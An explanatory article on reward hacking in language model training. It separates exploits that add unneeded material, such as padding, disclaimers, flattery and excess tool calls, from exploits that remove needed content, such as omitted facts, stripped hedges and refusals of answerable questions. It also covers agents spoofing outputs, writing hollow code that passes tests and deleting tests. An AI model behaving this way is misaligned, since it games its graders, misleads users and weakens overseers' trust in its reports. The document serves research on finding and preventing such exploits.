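# Reward exploits that add material and reward exploits that remove it in language model training

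## Two kinds of reward exploit and how to tell them apart

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system learns to score well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for. In language models it takes two broad forms. A model can add material that the task does not need, such as padding, flattery or a stock disclaimer, or it can leave out, cut short or blank out something that the task does need. Checking whether the output got longer or shorter fails to distinguish the two forms in several common cases, so a more reliable test is needed.

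### Training on a score

A language model writes by picking one word fragment after another, with some randomness, so the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs. Reinforcement learning relies on this variation. The model being trained is called the *policy* (a rule that turns a prompt into an output), whatever scores the output is the *grader*, and the score is the *reward*. A grader can be a person, a program that runs tests, a reward model trained to predict human preferences, or an "LLM judge", a language model instructed to grade.

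One round of training goes like this. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt. The grader scores each of them. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that the outputs with above-average scores become likelier and the rest become less likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common algorithm of this type, the size of the push depends on how far an output beats its own group. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, write it as

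$$\hat{A}_i = s(y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} s(y_k)$$

where $s(y_i)$ is the score of output $i$ and $n$ is the number of outputs in the group. Suppose four drafts score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6, so the best draft gets a push of +0.2, the worst gets −0.2, and the two in the middle get nothing. After many such rounds, whatever the high scorers had in common becomes the policy's habit. Nothing in the arithmetic depends on *why* a draft scored 0.8. If a clearer sentence and a pasted disclaimer each add 0.2, training reinforces both equally.

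For open-ended tasks, the score often comes from a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria for one prompt that the grader checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the reward is the weight of the desirable criteria that the output meets, plus the weight of the undesirable ones that it avoids, divided by the total weight, ignoring minus signs. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for stating an allergy and 3 for mentioning a pending blood test, and assigns −2 to irrelevant history. A note that states the allergy, omits the test and leaves out irrelevant history earns (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7.

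Any such number stands in for something else, as user ratings do for helpful conversation and passing unit tests does for working code, two examples from Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes $r^{\star}(x,y)$ for what the developers want from output $y$ on prompt $x$, and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ for the score that training uses. The difference, $r^{\star} - \tilde{r}$, is the proxy gap, and reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs that do well on $\tilde{r}$ while $r^{\star}$ gets worse. The paper attributes the gap to compression. A grader reduces truthfulness, tone and safety to one number, so outputs of very different quality can get the same score, and training drifts towards whichever of them is easiest to produce.

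Writers disagree about what "reward hacking" covers. A strict definition, which Wang and colleagues take from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues, counts only cases where optimizing the proxy reward lowers the expected value of the real objective, so a harmless extra sentence would not qualify. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* notes that some people use the term for exploits that training has reinforced, and others for "task gaming", where a model cheats on a task given in its prompt. A definition of intermediate breadth works best for comparing additions with removals. An *exploit* is a learned behaviour that raises the reward without serving the task, and reward hacking is the learning of one. Task gaming still helps to show what exploits look like, but a model that cheats because its instructions invited it to is not evidence of what training teaches.

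### Comparing an output with what the task requires

Suppose a policy drafts the handover note that a nurse on a hospital ward leaves for the next shift. The next nurse needs ten facts from it, including the patient's allergy, the current doses and a pending blood result. These ten facts are the *required content*. The policy's honest draft has ten sentences, one for each fact. Eight are right and two are wrong (say, an out-of-date dose and the wrong time for a scan).

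A padded version would keep all ten sentences and add ten true but unnecessary ones about the ward's visiting hours and the importance of handwashing. A cut version would keep five of the eight correct sentences and drop everything else.

Three figures measure the change in the note. *Recall*, or coverage, is the share of the required content that the output delivers, and a wrong sentence counts as delivering none of it. *Factual precision* is the share of the output's claims that are true. *Useful precision* is the share of its claims that are both true and needed.

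| Version | Sentences | Required facts delivered | Recall | Factual precision | Useful precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Padded | 20 | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Cut | 5 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Factual precision, the measure closest to the everyday sense of "accuracy", is higher for both the padded note and the cut note than for the honest one. Padding does not change recall, and the cut note has perfect useful precision, so both recall and useful precision are needed to tell the two altered notes from the honest one.

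The table also does not show that only three of the five sentences removed to make the cut version matter here. The other two were wrong and contained no required fact, so removing them does not lower recall. A note with just the eight correct sentences would have a recall of 0.80 and perfect precision on both counts, and removing the errors would count as good editing.

An *additive exploit* raises the reward by expanding the part of the output that the task does not require. A *removing exploit* raises it by delivering less of the required content. Both are defined relative to the honest output that the same policy could have produced. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether the policy learned to drop a fact or never knew it. Dai and colleagues build a baseline for each task by having a frozen model write an answer without seeing the rubric. An adversary that does see the rubric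 writes another answer, aiming to score as high as possible while being of as little use as possible. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a study of flattery, rules out ignorance by analysing only cases where the model gives the right answer to a neutral prompt. The same check would work for omissions. If the model includes the allergy in the note whenever it is not rewarded for leaving it out, ignorance does not explain the omission.

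Required content also has to come from the task rather than the rubric, because a rubric is only an attempt to write down the task's requirements. Dai and colleagues describe a finance task whose rubric contained an obsolete tax rate, so an answer with the current rate lost points. They attribute 14% of the exploit cases in their training runs to faulty rubrics of this kind. People can also disagree about what content is required. A pharmacist and a night nurse would probably not pick the same ten facts, so they would disagree about whether some sentences are padding.

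Length alone is not enough to tell whether an exploit has added or removed material. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a test set for reward models that pairs good answers with "hacked" ones. For the legal and compliance part, attorneys drafted or revised the good answers, and a language model rewrote each one to introduce a specific flaw while keeping its length and structure. Some of the flawed answers omit a required element of the reasoning, and others omit a necessary caveat. Across 784 pairs, the flawed answers average 1.01 times the word count of the good ones, so a word count would not reveal these omissions.

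Additive exploits are easier to spot by size if someone measures the added text separately. *Writing-Zero* (2025) found that a conventional reward model led a creative writing model to append justifications and praise of its own work. These extras averaged 417 units of length in responses that averaged 1,872, or about 22%. In a model trained with a different reward, the figures were 58 and 1,292, under 5%. This measurement works because a story does not need a paragraph on why it is good. Medical disclaimers are harder to judge this way because some patients need them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a policy can satisfy a criterion such as advising the user to consult a healthcare provider by adding boilerplate. When a model adds that advice to every answer, most of it is padding, but for some patients it is required content.

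### Borderline cases

A short output is not an exploit if it includes everything required. What is required depends partly on the request. If a full answer about a patient would require ten facts, but the user asks for only the three most urgent, a policy that supplies those three has not left out anything required.

Refusals are harder to classify because they deliver none of what the user asked for. If the request was legitimate, the policy could have met it, and declining scored better than trying, then the refusal is a removing exploit with a recall of zero. If declining was the right response, the refusal and its reason are the required content. The same reasoning covers answers that report a gap in knowledge. One medical rubric in the work of Dai and colleagues required specific studies with patient numbers and relapse figures, although nobody had ever run a trial on the question. An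 answer that invented the studies scored 0.69, while an honest answer that said there were no trials scored 0.14. The honest answer was complete, because the reader needed to know that no trials existed.

Hedging can add material or remove it. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video service. During a pilot, the model learned to append clauses naming several things the searcher might have meant, because the relevance score mildly favoured wider keyword coverage. This exploit is additive because the clauses came on top of the query. Replacing "allergic to penicillin" with "may be sensitive to some medicines" in a handover note removes a fact, even though the note stays the same length. Sometimes the task requires a hedge, and Liu and colleagues use the category "hedge stripping" for answers that lose an appropriate caveat. That is also removal, even though the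 result may read as a firmer and better answer.

Flattery can be divided in a similar way. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* separates *sycophantic praise*, exaggerated compliments before or around the answer, from *sycophantic agreement*, where the model echoes a user's false claim although it answers correctly when asked neutrally. Praise is additive when it leaves the answer intact, while agreement removes a correction the user needed. However, praise can also remove material, depending on what the user asked for. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most of the excessive praise it found overstated the quality of what the user had produced. Telling a user "this is a superb essay" is a useless extra if they only wanted a typo fixed, but it replaces the criticism they needed if they asked whether the essay was any good.

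Invented text that covers for missing work is the hardest case to classify, because it adds material while leaving out what the user needed. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) collects 3,632 recorded cheats by AI agents on computer tasks. Its labels include "hollow implementation", for code that passes the tests but contains no real logic (2,243 cases), and "output spoofing", for results the agent made up without computing them (1,071 cases). One cheat can carry both labels. The researchers had told the agents to look for ways past the checker, so these counts do not measure how often training produces such behaviour, but the cases illustrate it clearly. The user gets something that only resembles the working program or computed result they needed. Recall has fallen, so it is sensible to count this as removal, however long the substitute is. Invented material added to a complete answer still counts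 as additive.

Deleting a test removes a check on the program but leaves the program itself unchanged, so it is usually not a removing exploit. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) includes written rules against reward hacking, which the experimenters placed in the agents' workspace. The rules prohibit test manipulation, such as deleting tests or narrowing what they check, and separately prohibit "removing functionality that causes errors rather than fixing it." Removing a faulty export feature to stop its errors is a removing exploit, because the user asked for that feature. Deleting a test is also a removing exploit when the task is to write tests, because the tests are then the required content.

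### How existing classifications sort exploits

Researchers have sorted reward exploits in several ways, most of them based on where the weakness lies. Wang and colleagues use four levels. Feature-level exploits inflate surface traits that correlate with high scores, such as length or politeness. Representation-level exploits skip the intended work, for instance by fabricating a chain of reasoning. Evaluator-level exploits target the judge's blind spots, and environment-level exploits tamper with the tests, logs or tools around the task. Additions and removals occur at more than one level. Padding and sycophancy are both feature-level exploits, although a model that agrees with a false claim leaves out a correction. Selective compliance and concealed errors, which sound much like omission, are at the evaluator level along with the manipulation of judges.

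The categories in *HARVE* also mix the two kinds. Its "broken reasoning" group includes both answers that omit a required element and answers that state a legal burden backwards. Its "sycophantic" group includes both answers that agree too much with the user and answers with caveats removed.

Mahmoud and colleagues instead classify the grader's mistakes. They examined 53,447 instances in which the grader used in training credited a criterion that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In another 34.6%, the grader treated something unstated as if it were there. So roughly 70% of the wrongful credit went to content that was at least partly absent. It is unclear whether the policy removed the missing content or never supplied it, because these figures involve no comparison with an honest draft.

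Dai and colleagues come closest to drawing this distinction. They sorted 12,147 exploit cases by which part of the reward had failed. The largest group, 33%, is "missed negatives", in which the answer earns its points but also contains wrong or unsafe statements that no criterion penalizes. "Missed positives", in which a correct but minimal answer gets full marks because the rubric has no criterion for what it leaves out, make up 1%. They explain the difference by saying that the policy's exploits "add content and seldom withhold it."

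The 1% figure can miss exploits that remove material, because a language model assigned each case to the first category that fitted, and missed positives came last among the named categories. A further 29% of cases fall under "ambiguous rubrics", which includes answers that earn a criterion with a passing mention. Dai and colleagues describe answers that name every expected topic but omit the facts behind them, and such answers have poor recall whatever their label. Some missed negatives probably belong here too, since giving a wrong dose in place of the right one leaves out a required fact. However, the comparison used to pick the better answer tended to favour longer ones, which should have made bare-minimum exploits easier to catch. Withholding material without putting anything in its place was probably rare in these runs, but the categories cannot show how common substitution was.

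None of these classifications sorts exploits by whether they add unneeded material or remove needed material. This distinction is not an established taxonomy. It describes how the output differs from what the task requires, without identifying which part of the grader allowed the exploit.

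## How scoring rules reward added material

### Reward models that favour length and formatting

A learned reward model does not use a list of required content. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one a person preferred, and train the reward model to score the preferred answer higher. If preferred answers tend to be longer, the model can use length to predict preference, which is far easier to learn than whether a drug dose is right. Wang and colleagues call traits that survive compression into a single score "survivor features".

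*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that measured the effect. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference data: web questions with human preferences, technical questions ranked by upvotes, and synthetic dialogues. Answers grew longer on all three, and the average on web questions rose from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. To see how much of the higher reward came from length, they grouped answers into 20-token length bins and compared the model before and after training within each bin. With length held roughly constant, only 2% of the reward gain remained on web questions and 27% on dialogues. On technical questions 53% remained, but answers there were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

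They then threw out the reward model and trained on length alone, using

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target length. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting web answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, against 58% for answers trained with the real reward model. On the dialogues the figures were 64% and 63%.

One comparison suggests that length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. The web answers from the model trained on length averaged only 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and had a win rate of 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a training penalty for drifting far from the starting model ruled out repetition, so the model lengthened its answers by writing more descriptively. Some of the extra length was therefore probably useful.

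The preference data leaned only slightly towards longer answers. On the web questions, people preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length. On the technical questions, balancing the data so that long and short answers won equally often made the policy's answers shorter, and judges preferred them to those from standard training. On the dialogues, balancing reduced the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62.

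Later work found the same bias toward formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared answers containing bold text, lists, emojis or links with copies that had the same content but lacked that feature. An unbiased grader would choose the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose it in 89.5% of pairs for bold text, 86.75% for emojis and 75.75% for lists. Reward models varied more. One favoured bold text in 98% of pairs, showed no bias on lists and usually scored answers with links lower.

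These graders date from 2024, and newer ones may have different preferences. The more lasting result is that a small amount of data can create a bias. Zhang and colleagues' original reward model chose lists 51% of the time. When they added list-favouring pairs equal to 0.7% of its training data, the new reward model chose lists 77.5% of the time. Policies trained against biased reward models used more bold text and lists, and the increase was larger when the reward model kept scoring fresh outputs during training than when it scored a single batch at the start.

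### What an extra sentence does to a rubric score

A rubric seems to solve this problem, because it names the content that an answer should have. When all the weights are positive, as in the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, the rubric-coverage reward is

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k(y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k(y)$ is 1 if the grader judges that output $y$ meets it and 0 otherwise. This is a weighted form of recall. The denominator is the total weight of the rubric, which is fixed before the policy writes anything, so the length of the output does not enter the formula at all.

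Now add one sentence to a finished answer. Any presence-based criterion that the answer already meets will stay met, unless the new sentence contradicts an old one or confuses the grader. A criterion that the answer had missed might now be met, which raises the score. The score falls only if the sentence breaks an absence-based criterion, such as a rule against medically incorrect statements. If the sentence has probability $q$ of earning a criterion of weight $w$, and probability $r$ of breaking one of weight $v$, the expected change is

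$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta R] = \frac{q\,w - r\,v}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If a rubric has no absence-based criteria, the second term is zero, so adding the sentence has a positive expected value even if $q$ is tiny.

Suppose the rubric for the nurse's handover note gives one point for each of the ten required facts. The honest note and the padded one both include eight, so both score 0.8. Under this rubric, the padded note's ten extra sentences neither raise nor lower its score, although they give the next nurse twice as much to read.

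The tie breaks as soon as one added sentence happens to earn credit. Suppose the policy writes two honest drafts and two padded ones, and one padded draft includes a stock reminder to check doses against the chart. A lenient grader takes this as stating the current dose and gives the draft 0.9. The group's mean is now 0.825, so that draft gets a push of +0.075 and each of the others gets −0.025. On average, padded drafts gain 0.025 and honest drafts lose 0.025. The other nine added sentences in the 0.9 draft earned no credit, but training makes the whole draft more likely, including those nine sentences.

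Scoring rules can reward added material even when the grader makes no mistakes. The policy isn't given the rubric during training, so it has to cover whatever the rubric might contain, and a sentence that is useless to the reader might still match a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues' starting model scored 0.25 on medical prompts without the rubric and 0.75 with the criteria in its instructions, as judged by a panel of strong graders. Some of that gap comes from criteria that state the required fact, but some probably comes from the model not knowing which facts would count.

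### What happened in training

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. They trained on each set once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same outputs with the same rubrics but did not affect training. In a preliminary check, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of both.

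Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had just started to credit and calculated what share of that new credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected. Under the weak grader, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the policy's apparent improvement was therefore credit that no panel member would have given. Under the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak grader, showed much the same rise as the small one.

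Answers also grew more under the weak grader. In medicine, their average length rose 4.1-fold under the weak grader and 2.8-fold under the strong one. In science, the increases were 2.4-fold and 1.6-fold. This fits the expected-value formula, since a lenient grader raises the chance that a sentence earns credit. However, answers in medicine nearly tripled in length even under the strong grader, so lenient grading cannot be the whole explanation.

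The rubrics may account for much of the rest. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the remainder unclassified. About half of the total weight was for specific assertions, such as a fact about blood volume in pregnancy. Safety disclaimers had 8.4%, nearly as much as all the absence-based criteria. Rubrics probably favor presence because a writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might mislead or ramble.

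Over the medical run with the strong grader, the weighted share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The policy improved most on criteria that a stock sentence or a passing mention could satisfy. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Among the factual criteria, those that only required mentioning a topic gained 23.4 percentage points, while those that required a specific assertion gained 12.5.

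To find out whether the answers had become better, the researchers compared the final model from this run with the starting model in two ways. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three judge models compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Rating without the rubric | Starting model | Trained model |
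|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rise in completeness suggests that some of the added text was required content, so recall probably improved even by a standard independent of the rubric. Conciseness and relevance fell, which suggests that a lot of unneeded text was added too. Safety hardly changed, despite the new disclaimers.

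The verdict on overall quality in the rubric-free comparison is less decisive than it looks, because judges were told to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it gives an advantage to the model with shorter answers. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors, so an answer with three times as many claims would tend to score worse even if the same share of its claims were true. In a separate analysis that followed the same prompts through training, meeting more presence-based criteria correlated with more incorrect claims (0.20) but had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.01). The longer answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims, though each error still matters to a patient who acts on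 it.

The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, where absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The results were milder: length grew 1.7-fold, and the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The policy had trained on the original, lopsided rubrics in both cases, and only the prompts and the test changed, so the milder results don't show that training on better-balanced rubrics reduces padding. Testing whether heavier absence-based criteria would prevent it requires training on them, which Mahmoud and colleagues list as future work. They also ran each training set-up only once and describe the link between presence-based criteria and length as a correlation.

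### Rewarding recall with no charge for extras

A chemistry experiment comes closer to a causal test, because the researchers changed the reward and compared the resulting policies. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools, for example to look up a compound and then calculate its molar mass. Each question has a reference list of the calls needed, 3.15 on average. One version of the reward was pure recall, the share of the reference calls that the policy made with the right arguments, with no penalty for calls outside the list.

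Qwen-2.5-7B learned to call almost every tool. After 100 training steps, it made 18.33 calls per question, and about half of them repeated a tool it had already used. It selected 98% of the tools on the reference lists, but only 20% of its calls were to tools on those lists. In 97% of episodes, it used up its allowance without giving an answer. The exploit began by adding calls the task did not need, but it also became a removing exploit because those calls crowded out the answer the user had asked for.

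The remedy was to score precision along with recall, using their harmonic mean, known as F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the policy's calls that are on the reference list, and $R$ is the share of the reference list that the policy calls. An unnecessary call lowers $P$ and therefore the reward. Dariani and colleagues tried three rewards with a precision term like this. All three reduced the policy's calls to between 3.06 and 3.16 per question, and every episode ended before the allowance ran out. With the version they adopted, an LLM judge rated 60% of final answers correct, up from 54% before training, although the reward did not depend on the answer.

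With the precision term in the adopted reward, the policy selected 90% of the tools on the reference lists, up from 86% before training but below the 98% selected by the policy that called everything. Few people would prefer that other policy, since it never answers. Still, penalizing extra calls gives a policy some reason to leave out a call when it is unsure whether the task needs it.

The same formula distinguishes the two versions of the handover note, which rubric coverage could not do. With useful precision as $P$, the honest note scores 0.80 and the padded note, whose useful precision is only 0.40, scores 0.53. If $P were factual precision instead, the padded note would score 0.85, because its sentences about visiting hours are true, and the reward would favour the padding. The chemistry researchers did not face this problem because their reference list specifies which calls are needed,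 but few open-ended tasks come with such a list.

The experiment covers one small model on one benchmark, and the researchers deliberately left out the usual initial supervised training so that it would not dampen the effect of the reward. A milder case suggests that the mechanism is not limited to tool calls. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in video clips, with a reward that ignored synonyms. An extra synonym did not lower the reward, and each new word was another chance to match the right label, so the model produced long lists of overlapping emotions. The researchers tried three penalties for naming more emotions than the reference contained. One multiplied the reward by the number of reference labels divided by the number of words the model gave, so six guesses for three labels halved it. All three penalties stopped the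 long lists, and the model's test score fell only from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05, but the strictest penalty caused the reward to deteriorate during training.

### Flattery and user ratings

Users can also reward additions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it was "overly flattering or agreeable", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That account attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training in more detail.

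OpenAI trains on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift toward flattery.

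Adding a reward signal can lead training to reinforce flattery even if the original signal is unchanged. Suppose the original signal scores a flattering reply 0.2 lower than a plain one, while user ratings score it 0.3 higher. If the original signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, flattery changes the total reward by −0.15 and training discourages it. If the weights are equal, the change is +0.05 and training reinforces it. OpenAI did not publish its weights or any tests of each change on its own, so how much the ratings contributed remains uncertain.

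Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor safeguard against flattery because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. A reply that won approval by flattering the user would do well in both training and the trial.

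The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback, and by Sunday, about two days after the release was complete, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither account gives the time of the first complaints.

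OpenAI also reported behaviour that was not additive: the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A user who announces a rash plan is unlikely to give an immediate thumbs-down to a reply that encourages it instead of objecting.

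## How scoring rules reward leaving content out

A rubric coverage score divides by the total weight of a fixed list of items, so a policy loses credit for any item it leaves out. Rewards designed to stop models from inventing facts often have no such list. Instead, a grader splits the output into factual claims, checks each one against a source and turns the results into a score. The score doesn't count facts that the output omits, so the policy can often raise it by writing less.

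### Two ways to score factual claims

Suppose an output makes $T$ claims and the grader finds support for $S$ of them. The simplest reward is the ratio $S/T$, which is the factual precision of the handover note. If the policy adds a claim that has probability $p$ of being right, the expected ratio becomes

$$\frac{S + p}{T + 1}$$

which is higher than $S/T$ whenever $p$ is higher than $S/T$. A new claim therefore raises the score if it is safer than the average claim already there. Deletion works the other way round: removing a claim raises the expected score if that claim is riskier than average.

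If an output has ten claims and the policy can expect eight to be right, deleting a claim with a 50% chance of being right raises the expected ratio of right claims to total claims from 0.80 to 0.83. Adding a claim with a 95% chance would raise it from 0.80 to 0.81. Both changes raise the ratio whether or not the reader needs the claim. This rule therefore permits both kinds of exploit, since the policy can gain by deleting a dose it half remembers or by adding a remark about handwashing.

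An all-or-nothing rule gives 1 if every claim is right and 0 otherwise. If an output makes $n$ claims, each with an independent probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p^n$. Each further claim multiplies the expected score by $p$, which is at most 1, so adding a claim can never raise it. With claims that are 95% likely to be right, the expected score is 0.49 for 14 claims and 0.74 for 6. Under the ratio of right claims to total claims, the expected score is 0.95 in both cases. An output with no claims scores 1 under the all-or-nothing rule, because it contains nothing wrong.

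The three versions of the handover note score as follows:

| Version | Correct sentences | Ratio | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Padded | 18 of 20 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cut | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1 |

Both rules rank the cut note first, although it lacks half of what the next nurse needs. A careful edit that removed only the two wrong sentences would also score 1 under both rules. Neither rule rewards the policy for keeping the other three correct sentences, and the all-or-nothing rule favors dropping any of them that the policy is less than certain about.

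### An all-or-nothing reward in training

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, with an all-or-nothing reward. For questions that needed long answers, a judge model split each answer into claims and checked them against reference documents. An answer earned 1 if the judge found support for every claim and 0 otherwise. It could then lose up to 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text and up to 0.2 for giving little information.

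On Facts Grounding, a test in which the model answers from a supplied document, the share of MiMo-7B's responses that were fully correct rose from 35.0% to 82.3%. Over the same training, the average number of claims per response fell from 14.2 to 6.2. These figures come from a version of the training that ignored the model's reasoning and scored only its final answer. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that the checker accepted gives an estimate of what the policy dropped:

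| Test (MiMo-7B, before → after) | Fully correct responses | Claims per response | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts Grounding | 35.0% → 82.3% | 14.2 → 6.2 | 12.1 → 5.9 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| LongFact | 32.0% → 43.0% | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.4 | 3.6 → 1.5 |
| FactScore | 1.0% → 21.2% | 19.7 → 9.6 | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 6.5 |

On Facts Grounding, where the original model was mostly right, the policy lost about six supported claims per response while removing about two unsupported ones. On FactScore, which asks for biographies from memory, the original model got four claims in five wrong. Nearly all the claims removed there were errors, so the same reward had an effect close to good editing.

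Some of the six lost claims may have been padding. The test has no list of required content, so these figures can't show how far recall fell. The model that judged responses during training also scored the Facts Grounding test, and the policy may have learned to suit that judge, which would inflate the 82.3%. A different model with web search checked the other two tests, and claims per response fell on those as well. They also fell for Qwen3-4B on all three tests.

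The formula $p^n$ overstates the risk of adding claims to real answers. In MiMo-7B's original responses on Facts Grounding, 85.2% of claims had support. If each response made 14.2 independent claims at that rate, only about 10% of responses would be fully correct, but 35.0% actually were. Errors evidently cluster in some responses, so adding a claim to an otherwise sound answer is safer than the formula implies.

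Refusals could also have raised scores on the long-answer tests, because the researchers counted a response with no claims as fully correct. They report that the trained MiMo-7B refused about 20% of the FactScore questions and Qwen3-4B about 30%. Refusals could account for nearly all of the rise in MiMo-7B's score from 1.0% to 21.2%. A model should decline to write a biography of someone it knows nothing about, but it would get the same score for declining when it knew enough to answer.

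For short questions, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so refusing was the better choice only when the chance of being right was below 10%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-4B's wrong-answer rate fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, but its correct-answer rate also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%. The models learned to avoid wrong answers faster than they learned to give correct ones. On the trivia questions, MiMo-7B's errors dropped steeply in the first 40 training steps, and most of the gain in correct answers came later.

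The model's refusals also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, only half of the training prompts included an instruction to admit ignorance. Without that instruction at test time, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

Wang, Yang and colleagues describe the overly brief answers as reward hacking and tried three ways to restore detail. One was the penalty of up to 0.2 for giving little information, which was already part of the reward. It was too weak, probably because a short answer could still score higher after the full penalty. If each claim is 95% likely to be right, the 14-claim answer has an expected score of 0.49, while the 6-claim answer has an expected score of 0.74, which falls to 0.54 after the full penalty.

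The researchers next had a judge compare each answer with one from the model before training, and they rewarded the new answer if it was more informative, regardless of accuracy. The number of claims hardly rose. They suspect that the original model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the short ones anyway.

The last attempt rewarded the number of claims directly, as a fraction of the number in the original model's answer. This made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the three methods on all three tests. Every claim raises the count, so this reward encourages the model to add claims whether or not they are true or needed.

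The researchers also tried the plain ratio in place of the all-or-nothing score. The ratio had a slight advantage in the accuracy of individual claims and a smaller one in the share of fully correct responses. The researchers did not investigate the difference further.

### Refusals, filler and one-word answers

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models using five published methods for making them more factual. None of the published results replicated in full, and none of the methods gave a substantial gain over the untrained model on a common set of tests. Some of the rewards encouraged policies to leave content out, and another encouraged them to add filler.

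A method called KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. If an attempt has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1$$

so declining is the better choice whenever $p$ is below two thirds. That is a much stronger incentive to refuse than the 10% threshold in the work of Wang, Yang and colleagues. In four of the five training runs, the policy ended up declining at least 97% of questions.

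The fifth run used the same reward, but its refusal rate stayed around 0.2%. It used a lower learning rate and followed a round of supervised training, which had cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% in one check on 300 questions. Training with a reward can only reinforce outputs the policy produces, so a policy that rarely refuses may never learn the exploit, however well refusing would score. Supervised training was not enough by itself, since a run that included it at the higher learning rate still collapsed into refusals.

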